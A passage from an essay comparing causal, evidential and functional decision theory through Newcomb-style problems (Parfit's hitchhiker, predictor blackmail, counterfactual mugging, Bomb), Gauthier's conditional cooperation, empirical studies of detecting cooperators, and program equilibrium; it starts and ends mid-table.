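| Between the predictions | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| After both predictions | $1,000 | $0 |

A rule to follow any plan that was once the best would require her both to accept and to refuse the bill. She should accept, because evaluating plans from before both predictions takes all of the money into account.

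Greene considers starting from the agent's birth, but then a prediction made just before her birth would call for a different act from one made just after, so he prefers to start from the beginning of everything. He also thinks a point in time works better than the initial beliefs that Meacham uses, because someone without any evidence wouldn't know whether the prediction had already happened. If she thought there was less than a 0.1% chance that it was still to come, a plan to give up $1,000 for a million would no longer be worth it to her. This objection applies to the causal version of Meacham's theory but not to the evidential version, under which her strategy is evidence about the prediction whenever it is made.

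Greene's proposal is close to the decision procedure a follower of CDT would adopt if it could rewrite itself before anything else had happened. No predictor could have scanned it before then, so the awkward 11:30 cutoff disappears. But nobody could have made a plan at the beginning of the universe. A defender of CDT can agree that such a plan would have been excellent, because it would have influenced the predictor, and still deny that an influence the agent never had gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

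She must also ignore some of what she has learned since the beginning. Greene lets her change her plan if she discovers that the predictor is unreliable, but not if she sees that the million is already there. The best justification is probably that her plan could have influenced the prediction but not the predictor's reliability. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but no easier to follow when she can see the million.

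### Committing oneself to be irrational

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their daughter in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. A defender of CDT can admit to wanting a daughter who is disposed to take one box, because wanting someone to have a disposition doesn't require thinking that the acts it produces are rational.

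Elias Schmied bases his position on this difference in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*. He suggests leaving the question of which acts are rational to academic decision theory, while commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He mainly recommends making a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied argues that people who make this commitment will act as FDT recommends, without having to believe that they can change the past or that giving up the $1,000 is rational.

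An agent would still need something like EDT or CDT to work out which commitments would have been good. Schmied treats this as a separate question from whether to act on them. The distinction is useful because people often reject FDT as a whole when they object only to its claim that a seemingly pointless sacrifice is rational. They could reject that claim and still want to become someone who would make the sacrifice.

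Schmied goes too far in calling the great commitment "tautologically" good. It is trivially good to make whatever commitments are good to make now. But the great commitment also covers commitments that would have been good only if made earlier. An agent who follows CDT at 11:30 has a reason to commit to taking one box if the scan is at noon, but not if it was at 11:00.

He answers in a footnote that people hardly ever face this difficulty, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That is probably true of most people. But in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has already examined the agent before she hears of the offer. If she accepts CDT and hasn't made the great commitment by then, she has no reason to make it for this case.

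Schmied doesn't fully accept his own proposal. He offers it as common ground and says he prefers a view closer to that of LessWrong's writers. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the essay, he argues that their full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that those commitments are true.

Schwarz, who compared a bound agent to an automaton, separates binding from rational choice even more sharply. An agent who has bound herself to take one box no longer decides anything when she takes it, so he concludes that an agent "can't rationally decide to one-box", although a rational agent may end up doing it.

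Schwarz thinks theories like FDT and Fisher's result from taking a further step. Someone first imagines an agent who has made herself blindly do whatever successful agents do. It then seems that she needn't do it blindly, since she could deliberately choose those acts because successful agents are disposed to perform them. Schwarz accepts that binding oneself can be useful, but he doesn't think this makes the deliberate choice rational.

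His account fits a commitment to one particular act, such as taking one box this afternoon, better than it fits a general policy. Someone who has made Schmied's great commitment has to work out what it requires in each new situation. She needs to know how accurate the predictor is, what it responds to and what she would have bound herself to do. In the essay's longest example, which involves a bomb, the agent does all this, reaches for the other box anyway, and finds that he can't bring himself to take it. He has plainly been deliberating, even if keeping the commitment was no longer up to him.

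## Does a fixed policy pay in other problems with predictors?

Newcomb's problem pays one-boxers a million dollars, so a policy of taking one box can be expected to do well there, but the same way of deciding may not do well in other problems. An agent with a fixed policy does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to before the prediction, without any outside arrangement to hold her to it. FDT, updateless decision theory and Schmied's great commitment all recommend roughly this. Against most predictors, she does better on average than a follower of CDT or EDT. But her policy sometimes requires her to accept a frightening loss, and against at least one demon it is a mistake.

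### Parfit's hitchhiker

A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares, who adapted the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, treat dying as a loss of $1,000,000.

Once she is safely in the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. A woman who follows either theory and knows herself well will realize this in the desert. She therefore can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest passengers, the expected losses are:

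Will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Will not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Being someone who will pay is worth $979,010 to her, exactly as much as a policy of taking one box when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is 99% accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent. In both, the agent gives up $1,000 after learning that the prediction was favorable. They ask why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Perhaps death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, or perhaps it matters that keeping the money means betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But if the philosophers think she has a moral reason to pay, they are responding to a real difference between the cases, since nobody owes Newcomb's predictor anything.

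An outside device would work very well here. The woman and the driver meet before the driver decides, both want the deal, and any enforceable penalty above $1,000 would make her pay. A follower of CDT would gladly sign such a contract. The only obstacle is that, in the story, the driver has no way to enforce one.

Without a contract, a woman with a fixed policy pays the driver, and so does a resolute chooser in McClennen's sense. Gauthier would approve, because even after paying, the woman is far better off than if she had never assured the driver that she would pay.

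### Blackmail by a predictor

Blackmail reverses the hitchhiker's situation, because the agent benefits from being someone who will not pay. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to be ruined, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

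A victim who follows CDT or EDT will pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. If the victim has a fixed policy of refusing, a blackmailer who predicts accurately leaves her alone.

The policy is less attractive if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. An agent who follows FDT will therefore refuse even when she has the letter in her hand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and she will lose $1,000,000. If the probability of this mistake is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

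A device that prevents payment has to be in place before the blackmailer makes her prediction. A fine for paying would have to be very large, because paying saves the victim $999,000 once the program is running. If the blackmailer threatened her by mistake, the victim would also offer whoever held her bond a lot of money to release her. It would be safer for her bank to block the transfer, much as a time lock protects the manager of a vault. Followers of both CDT and EDT would want such a device, but if the predictor is perfect, it is worth only the $1,000 it saves.

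In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case where refusing blackmail looks much worse. The victim can avoid ruin by paying just $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He accepts that people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, but this victim has already received one and can no longer avoid being threatened. He admits that he can't prove his view from premises his opponents would accept.

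One reader objected that a perfect blackmailer would never threaten a refuser, so the situation in which FDT does badly is impossible. Schwarz answered that he had a fallible blackmailer in mind. But if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of refusing to pay $1 is worthwhile only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. If she is very good but errs more often than that, FDT agrees with Schwarz that the victim should pay.

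### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker and blackmail cases, the agent usually gets the benefit of her policy. *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, describes an agent who has already missed out on that benefit. Omega tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows that Omega is honest and predicts her accurately, and that nothing else depends on her answer.

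Judged before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

But the agent first hears about the bet after the coin has landed. Handing over $100 won't bring back the chance of winning $10,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. An agent who always refuses neither gains nor loses money, whichever way the coin lands.

If the agent had known about the toss beforehand, she could have arranged a fine of more than $100 for refusing to pay. Both CDT and EDT would recommend this, because Omega would take the fine into account when predicting her choice. But in Nesov's story, she learns of Omega, the bet and the result at the same time. Signing a contract at that point would only guarantee that she lost $100. To benefit, she would have needed an earlier contract covering a bet that she had no reason to expect and that nobody had described to her.

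A fixed policy doesn't require foreseeing the particular problem. If someone has long been disposed to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to, she can apply that policy to a bet she has never heard of. This gives effective commitment a clear practical advantage over formal commitment, since a contract covers only the situations its drafters anticipated.

The agent who pays on tails is still $100 poorer than if she had been a refuser, so Gauthier's condition for a single commitment doesn't support paying. His argument about policies might, if her policy had brought her enough in the past. Her loss is somewhat like an insurance premium, which isn't wasted just because the house never burns down, but a homeowner agrees to the premium before knowing whether there will be a fire, and this agent never agreed to anything.

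Paying looks more sensible in a slightly different version, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays now gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying on heads has no influence on what Omega predicted about tails.

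### Bomb

If an agent should accept a loss because of what her policy would have gained her, how large a loss should she accept? The bomb that Schmied's agent faced comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which MacAskill (2019) tried to make the loss as repellent as possible. In the original case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100.

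A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to predict which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor put nothing in either box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She also left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

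CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's procedure chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too and there would be no bomb.

MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. He argues that any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who knows exactly what each option's payoff will be should choose the option with the highest payoff. This agent knows that taking Left means burning to death and taking Right means losing $100. Some object that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and he answers that a similar principle would cover near certainty.

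Guaranteed Payoffs forbids taking Left, which would clearly be horrifying. But it also forbids a selfish hitchhiker from paying the driver once she is safe, and many people think she should pay. Anyone who agrees has to reject the principle or explain why the hitchhiker is an exception.

The main defence of taking Left looks at the choice before the prediction. A policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. A policy of taking Left saves that money, but it kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases. If *D* is the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death, the second policy is better in advance when

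*D* ÷ 10²⁴ < $100

so *D* would have to be at least $10²⁶ to make taking Right the better policy. People routinely accept far greater risks to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. (Someone who thinks that no amount of money could compensate for any risk of such a death will prefer a policy of taking Right, but she will also find it difficult to leave the house.)

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless decision theory, defended Left on these grounds in comments on MacAskill's critique. He compares objecting to the policy because of the bomb to taking a bet at a trillion trillion to one in your favour, losing, and then calling the bet irrational. He also argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across everything that account allows. Almost nobody with a policy of taking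 Left would ever see the bomb, so that outcome should count for almost nothing.

MacAskill had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Suppose someone initially expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Her initial beliefs favor avocado, but she should obviously have hummus. Demski replied that she should use her initial beliefs to choose a policy, not a sandwich, and that even by those beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. This answers the example, but not the view that an agent who has seen a bomb should no longer care how well her policy does elsewhere.

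Another comment pointed out that the result depends on what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, a better policy for the real agent is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will then expect the real agent to take Left, so it will leave Left empty. If it puts a bomb there by mistake, the agent sees the bomb, takes Right and pays $100. The bomb is therefore a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

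In that case, an agent who sees the bomb can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. The commenter suggested that a selfish agent would still take Right. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses, and if she is real, taking Left will kill her. Someone replied that the same selfish agent, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left, so her choice of Right just reflects her failure to do so. The commenter answered that she had not bound herself, so it was rational to take Right, and the other person agreed.

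To bind herself with an outside device, she would have needed something like a lock on the right-hand box. An ordinary fine would not have been enough, because hardly any penalty is worse than burning to death. CDT would recommend installing the lock only before the predictor ran the simulation. EDT would recommend it at any time before she saw what was in the boxes, since having the lock would be evidence that Left was empty.

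*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, restates Bomb as a more familiar problem, a ransomware attack. A hacker can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. He loses by attacking a company that refuses to pay, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that never pays is almost always safe, but once in a trillion trillion cases the hacker misjudges it and it loses its data. According to the post, refusing is a good policy despite this rare loss. Critics judge the refusal only in the case where the hacker has already attacked, while defenders judge the policy across all cases. The post considers this an old argument in game theory about whether to honour a commitment once doing so is no longer beneficial.

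Another complaint in the post is that setting a gruesome death against $100 tempts people to play safe. The complaint is reasonable, but smaller stakes wouldn't remove the disagreement. An agent who pays Omega $100 on tails also accepts a sure loss because of what her policy would have gained her if the coin had landed heads.

Someone who had always meant to take Left and then saw a bomb there would have a more practical reason to hesitate, because she should suspect that the predictor is less reliable than she had heard. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the policy of taking Left is worthwhile only when the predictor errs less than once in 10,000 cases. MacAskill avoids the issue by stipulating the error rate, but nobody outside a thought experiment could be so sure of it.

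### Newcomb's Revenge

Even in Bomb, the fixed policy has better prospects in advance. Schwarz designed Newcomb's Revenge to show that a fixed policy doesn't always have this advantage. In that problem everyone takes both boxes, but the demon has rewarded only those who would also take both in Newcomb's problem. If the demon is never wrong, people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000.

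Whether it pays to be a one-boxer therefore depends on which predictor one is likely to meet. Suppose that both are perfect, that an agent will meet exactly one of them, and that *p* is the probability that it will be Newcomb's. The expected winnings are:

One-boxer: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Two-boxer: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000

Being a one-boxer is better if

*p* × $999,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

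which holds when *p* exceeds about 0.50025. The threshold is slightly above one half because a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, whereas nobody leaves anything behind in Newcomb's Revenge.

An outside device can do harm here. A contract that penalizes taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would cost the agent $1,000,000 if she signed it before the demon examined her. If she knew the demon was coming, she would want a contract that penalized one-boxing instead. A follower of CDT needs no device, since she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem anyway. A follower of EDT who is not bound by a contract would take one box in that problem, so she leaves with $1,000.

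The reader who disagreed with Schwarz about the demon thought that situations like Newcomb's problem are much more common in everyday life than situations like the demon case. People often decide whether to trust someone with power or money by judging her character, and she does best by being trustworthy and passing up some money she could take.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also links predictors to ordinary life by comparing modelling how someone decides with judging her by her reputation. The comparison doesn't clearly favour FDT, because a reputation depends largely on past behaviour, so a follower of CDT also has a reason to keep her promises while other people are watching. The theories recommend different actions only when nobody will find out about a broken promise or it will make no difference if they do, as when the hitchhiker reaches the city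 and will never need a lift again.

Schwarz replied to his reader that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or time in prison, but that real people also care about others, doing the right thing, their integrity and reputation, and punishing unfair offers. Someone who would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000 will pay even if she follows CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he suggests that a proud person might similarly rather expose her blackmailer than pay. If he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about what happens to others.

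This is a plausible account of why people keep promises, and it explains why the hitchhiker's case seems easier than Newcomb's problem. It is less convincing for large sacrifices. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the victim of blackmail would have to value her pride at more than $999,000. It is also unclear which ordinary preference would lead someone to pay Omega on tails, since she made no promise and Omega did her no favour. This isn't a problem for Schwarz, who doesn't think she should pay. He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in our world by following FDT, but he doesn't accept that this makes its recommendations correct.

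### Which problems are fair?

The table compares the results in all five problems. The device must be in place before the prediction. The last column describes an agent who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

| Problem | With an outside device | Unbound follower of CDT or EDT | Agent with a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Usually reaches the city and pays $1,000 | Usually dies in the desert | Usually reaches the city and pays $1,000 |
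| Blackmail | Usually receives no threat | Receives a threat and pays $1,000 | Usually receives no threat, but loses $1,000,000 after a mistaken one |
| Counterfactual mugging | Averages $4,950, but only with advance notice of the toss | Refuses and gets $0 | Averages $4,950, but loses $100 on tails |
| Bomb | With Right locked, saves $100 but burns once in a trillion trillion cases | Pays $100 and lives | Saves $100 but burns once in a trillion trillion cases |
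| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 if bound to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, $1,001,000 if bound to two-boxing | $1,001,000 under CDT, $1,000 under EDT | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares would not count the last row against FDT, since they defend it only in fair problems, where the result depends on what the agent does in that problem. The other four problems are fair in this sense if what the agent does includes what she would have done had the coin or the prediction come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a mind reader very like Schwarz's demon, and dismissed the case because one can always design a problem that punishes agents for behaving rationally in a different problem, whichever theory they follow.

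Some restriction like this is necessary. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 LessWrong post, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, but a government could just as easily torture followers of CDT.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the word "depends" hides the original disagreement. If the word means that an act is evidence about the result, EDT often does better than FDT, and its defenders will say that this is the right comparison. If it means that an act influences the result, a defender of CDT will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is in the opaque box, which she cannot control. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks only a supporter of FDT would choose it.

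He also offers a case in which he thinks FDT makes people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather live miserably than never have existed. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might not have had him, so FDT recommends that he have them. A man who follows CDT, and whose father also faced this choice and followed FDT, stays childless and happy.

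*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* replies that this comparison is unfair, since the man who follows CDT exists only because his father followed FDT. If fathers and sons always followed the same theory, followers of FDT would have children and be miserable, while followers of CDT would never have been born. The man prefers the first result. This is a fair point, but it changes Schwarz's example. Some people do have fathers who reasoned differently from them, and it isn't obvious why a decision theory shouldn't have to advise those people.

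MacAskill thinks that a theory's claimed success in fair problems is a weak argument for it until somebody can define those problems and explain why they matter. He also doubts that there is a general answer to which theory one should want one's daughter to follow, since the answer depends on what the world is like. He suggests using CDT to assess acts and characters separately. If blackmailers can tell who would refuse to pay, the best kind of person to be is one who would refuse, but paying can still be the right act. MacAskill doesn't regard this as a contradiction, because the act and the character have different effects. On his view, whether an agent should become someone with a fixed policy depends on which predictors she is likely to meet, including unfair ones.

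## What changes when others see a commitment only imperfectly?

Most of the predictors discussed so far hardly ever make mistakes. Leong noted that people are far worse than a perfect predictor at reading one another, and this changes the value of a commitment. Other people don't reward a resolution they haven't detected, and they can reward a convincing bluff as much as a real commitment.

Suppose that Parfit's driver picks up a fraction *a* of the people who would pay and a fraction *b* of the people who wouldn't. As before, paying costs $1,000 and dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The expected losses are:

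Will pay: *a* × $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000

Will not pay: (1 − *b*) × $1,000,000

If the driver can't tell the two kinds of people apart, *a* equals *b*, and those who will pay lose $1,000 per lift without getting lifts more often. It is better to be someone who will pay once *a*/*b* exceeds about 1.001, which requires only a slight ability to tell them apart. A good enough liar still does best, since she gets the lift as often as those who will pay and keeps the money.

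The same is true of outside arrangements such as contracts. If the woman had left a genuine contract at home, it would make her pay but wouldn't persuade the driver, who couldn't see it. A forged contract might persuade the driver even though it wouldn't make her pay.

Commitment can benefit the hitchhiker even if the driver is poor at detecting it, because the lift is worth a thousand times what she pays for it. Detection has to be much more accurate when cooperation brings a smaller gain and a mistake exposes the cooperator to exploitation.

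### Gauthier's translucent people

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier worked out how much better than chance others must be at recognizing a commitment for it to be worth making. He assumed that people are translucent, which means that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Some people are defectors (Gauthier's "straightforward maximizers"), who always do what is best for themselves at the time. Others are conditional cooperators (his "constrained maximizers"), who cooperate with anyone they take to be like themselves.

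They meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player's payoffs are as follows, where *c* is less than 1 but more than *n*, and *n* is more than 0:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *c* | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | *n* |

Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a defector exploits one of them. In all other meetings both players defect and get *n*.

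A conditional cooperator can therefore count on *n*, with two adjustments. With probability *rp* it meets and recognises one of its own kind, which raises its payoff from *n* to *c*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* it meets a defector who exploits it, which lowers its payoff from *n* to 0. A defector also starts from *n*, and with probability *rq* it exploits someone and gets 1. The expected payoffs are:

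Conditional cooperator: *n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

Defector: *n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

Conditional cooperation pays better if

*rp*(*c* − *n*) > *rq*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*qn*

and dividing both sides by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/(*r*(*c* − *n*))

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from mutual cooperation. The second term reflects what conditional cooperators lose to defectors and grows as conditional cooperators become rarer.

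If *c* is 2/3, *n* is 1/3 and half the population are conditional cooperators, the terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q* for conditional cooperators to do better than defectors. When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, both groups average 0.4. If *q* falls to 0.1, conditional cooperators average about 0.417 and defectors about 0.367.

With these payoffs, the threshold is 1 + 1/*r*. It is 11 if only a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators and about 2.1 if nine tenths are, and it never falls below 2. So conditional cooperation is hard to start but easier to keep going. Larger gains from cooperation also lower the threshold. If *c* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.1, the threshold in an evenly divided population is only 1.25.

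Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model. One conditional cooperator may trust another who doesn't trust it in return, in which case the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Suppose that each judges the other independently, trusting a fellow cooperator with probability *a* and a defector with probability *b*. With payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3, the condition keeps the same form:

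*a*/*b* > 1 + 1/*r*

In an evenly divided population, conditional cooperators must therefore be three times as likely to trust one another as to trust a defector.

Franssen's more serious objection is that Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules. Such a person can take *r* as given. If everybody is choosing a disposition strategically, *r* depends on what they all choose, and they can't use the inequality to work out what to expect of one another. The inequality still shows which disposition does better in a population of a given make-up.

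Gauthier's model also treats *p* and *q* as fixed, although defectors have a reason to imitate cooperators. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer suggested that emotions limit this imitation. Sympathy and gratitude make people generous and also show in their behaviour, in ways that are hard to fake without feeling them. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) points out a weakness in this idea. If the signs bring rewards, natural selection will favour any mutation that lets defectors produce them easily. The result could be an arms race between deceivers and sceptics, in which people often cooperate and occasionally exploit each other.

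### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank tested the idea in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. Everyone knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and they could make promises about it that nobody would enforce. Each person then played the other two and predicted what each would do. The payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0 were in the same proportions as Gauthier's 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

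The predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled the results with those of two earlier replications, giving about 700 people and nearly 1,400 predictions. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 would mean that people can't tell cooperators from defectors. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

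The results varied a lot between studies. In one of the three new studies, predictions were no better than chance, while another found an odds ratio of 4. The share of correct predictions would be misleading because so many people cooperate.

 

In the first new study, participants who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, compared with the 74.5% expected by chance. The pooled figure also excludes participants who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them and were right.

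An odds ratio of 2.19 is well short of what Gauthier's conditional cooperators need, and the ratio *a*/*b* is smaller still. With these payoffs, the threshold for *a*/*b* never falls below 2. If people expect cooperation from 75% of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that they also expect it from about 58% of defectors, so *a*/*b* is only 1.3. If they trusted everyone from whom they expected cooperation, defectors would therefore do better than cooperators whatever the mix of the population.

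*Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports the same pattern in actual earnings. Subjects predicted one another's choices better than chance, but selfish subjects still earned more than conditional cooperators. The title refers to a thought experiment in biology about a gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one.

People are worse at predicting one another's choices when they have less information. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then chose, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or hand it over, in which case the experimenters doubled it. The students handed it over 66% of the time, but their guesses about one another were no better than chance. People who watched a video of the conversation without knowing about the game came closest to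 beating chance, and they were reliably accurate only about the opposite sex. An earlier study had linked crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face to selfish play, but these did not predict the students' choices.

The result may differ from the 1993 experiment because participants did not know about the game in advance. Manson and colleagues point out that people who know about the game can say what they are going to do, so their partners only have to spot a lie. This is closer to the hitchhiker's situation, where the driver needs to tell whether a promise is sincere more than to judge the hitchhiker's character.

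Faces alone seem to reveal very little about whether a stranger can be trusted. In two studies with 131 and 266 students, *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* found no relation between how trustworthy people judged a stranger to be and how the stranger behaved, even though people were paid for accurate judgments. A review, *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, concludes that people have a small but real ability to detect cooperators after meeting them or watching them on video, but find it harder from photographs.

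Even this modest ability would be more than enough to make a disposition to pay worthwhile for the hitchhiker. If the driver picks up 75% of the people who would pay and 58% of those who wouldn't, the disposition is worth about $170,000 to the hitchhiker. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between strangers, a deposit would be more useful than a disposition to cooperate. With Gauthier's payoffs, anyone who would forfeit a deposit of more than 1/3 by defecting does better to cooperate whatever the other player does, and a stranger can check a deposit far more easily than a disposition.

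### Programs that read each other

Detection errors disappear if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Even then, conditional strategies must be defined carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of one player whose strategy is to do what the other does, and a second whose strategy is to do the opposite of what the first does. No pair of acts satisfies both strategies. If both players imitate each other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their strategies don't determine which.

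The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided these tangles by arranging strategies in levels. On the first level, a player cooperates or defects. On the second, Column chooses how to respond to each of Row's acts, for example by imitating Row. On the third, Row chooses how to respond to each of Column's strategies. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Column imitates Row, and Row cooperates with an imitator but defects against every other strategy. Column gains nothing by switching, because Row would then defect, and Row gains nothing by defecting against an imitator, because Column would defect too.

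The encyclopedia raises an obvious doubt about this. A strategy here is an intention that the other player can see, and it isn't clear why anyone should expect a player to carry it out when the player would do better by ignoring it. The philosopher Peter Danielson's approach removes the doubt by treating the strategy as an algorithm that makes the player what it is. Once the algorithm is running, the player has no further decision in which it could abandon the strategy.

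The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this into a general theory in *Program equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, each program receives the text of the other as input, and the programs then choose the acts. A very simple program is enough for cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma:

1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
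3. Otherwise, defect.

With Gauthier's payoffs, each player gets 2/3 if both submit this program. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1/3. So neither player can gain by switching, even though the game is played only once and nobody punishes defection afterwards.

The program responds to the other program's text rather than its behaviour, so an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two programs that follow the same rule defect against each other. Two people who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would both end up with 1/3, so in practice the players would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand.

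Alternatively, each program can run the other and copy what it does. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever acts. Danielson had to use approximations to get conditional cooperators that could cooperate with their own copies. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved the problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain then copies the cooperation. A program that always defects gets 1/3 + 2ε/3 against it, which is only 0.34 when ε is 0.01.

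A program can also prove things about another program without running it. In a 2014 paper, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that two copies of this program cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. If it is provable that both programs cooperate, each will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The programs can prove this about themselves, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs that search for proofs only up to a certain length.

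Tennenholtz showed that matching programs can support practically any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2025) proved that programs that simulate each other can do the same if and only if they share a source of random numbers.

All of this assumes that each player runs the program they show. A player who can show one program and run another is in the same position as the hitchhiker with a forged contract.

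### Racing to commit

Being easy to read also has a disadvantage, because other people can adapt to what they see. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

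His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Suppose that each driver's payoffs are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
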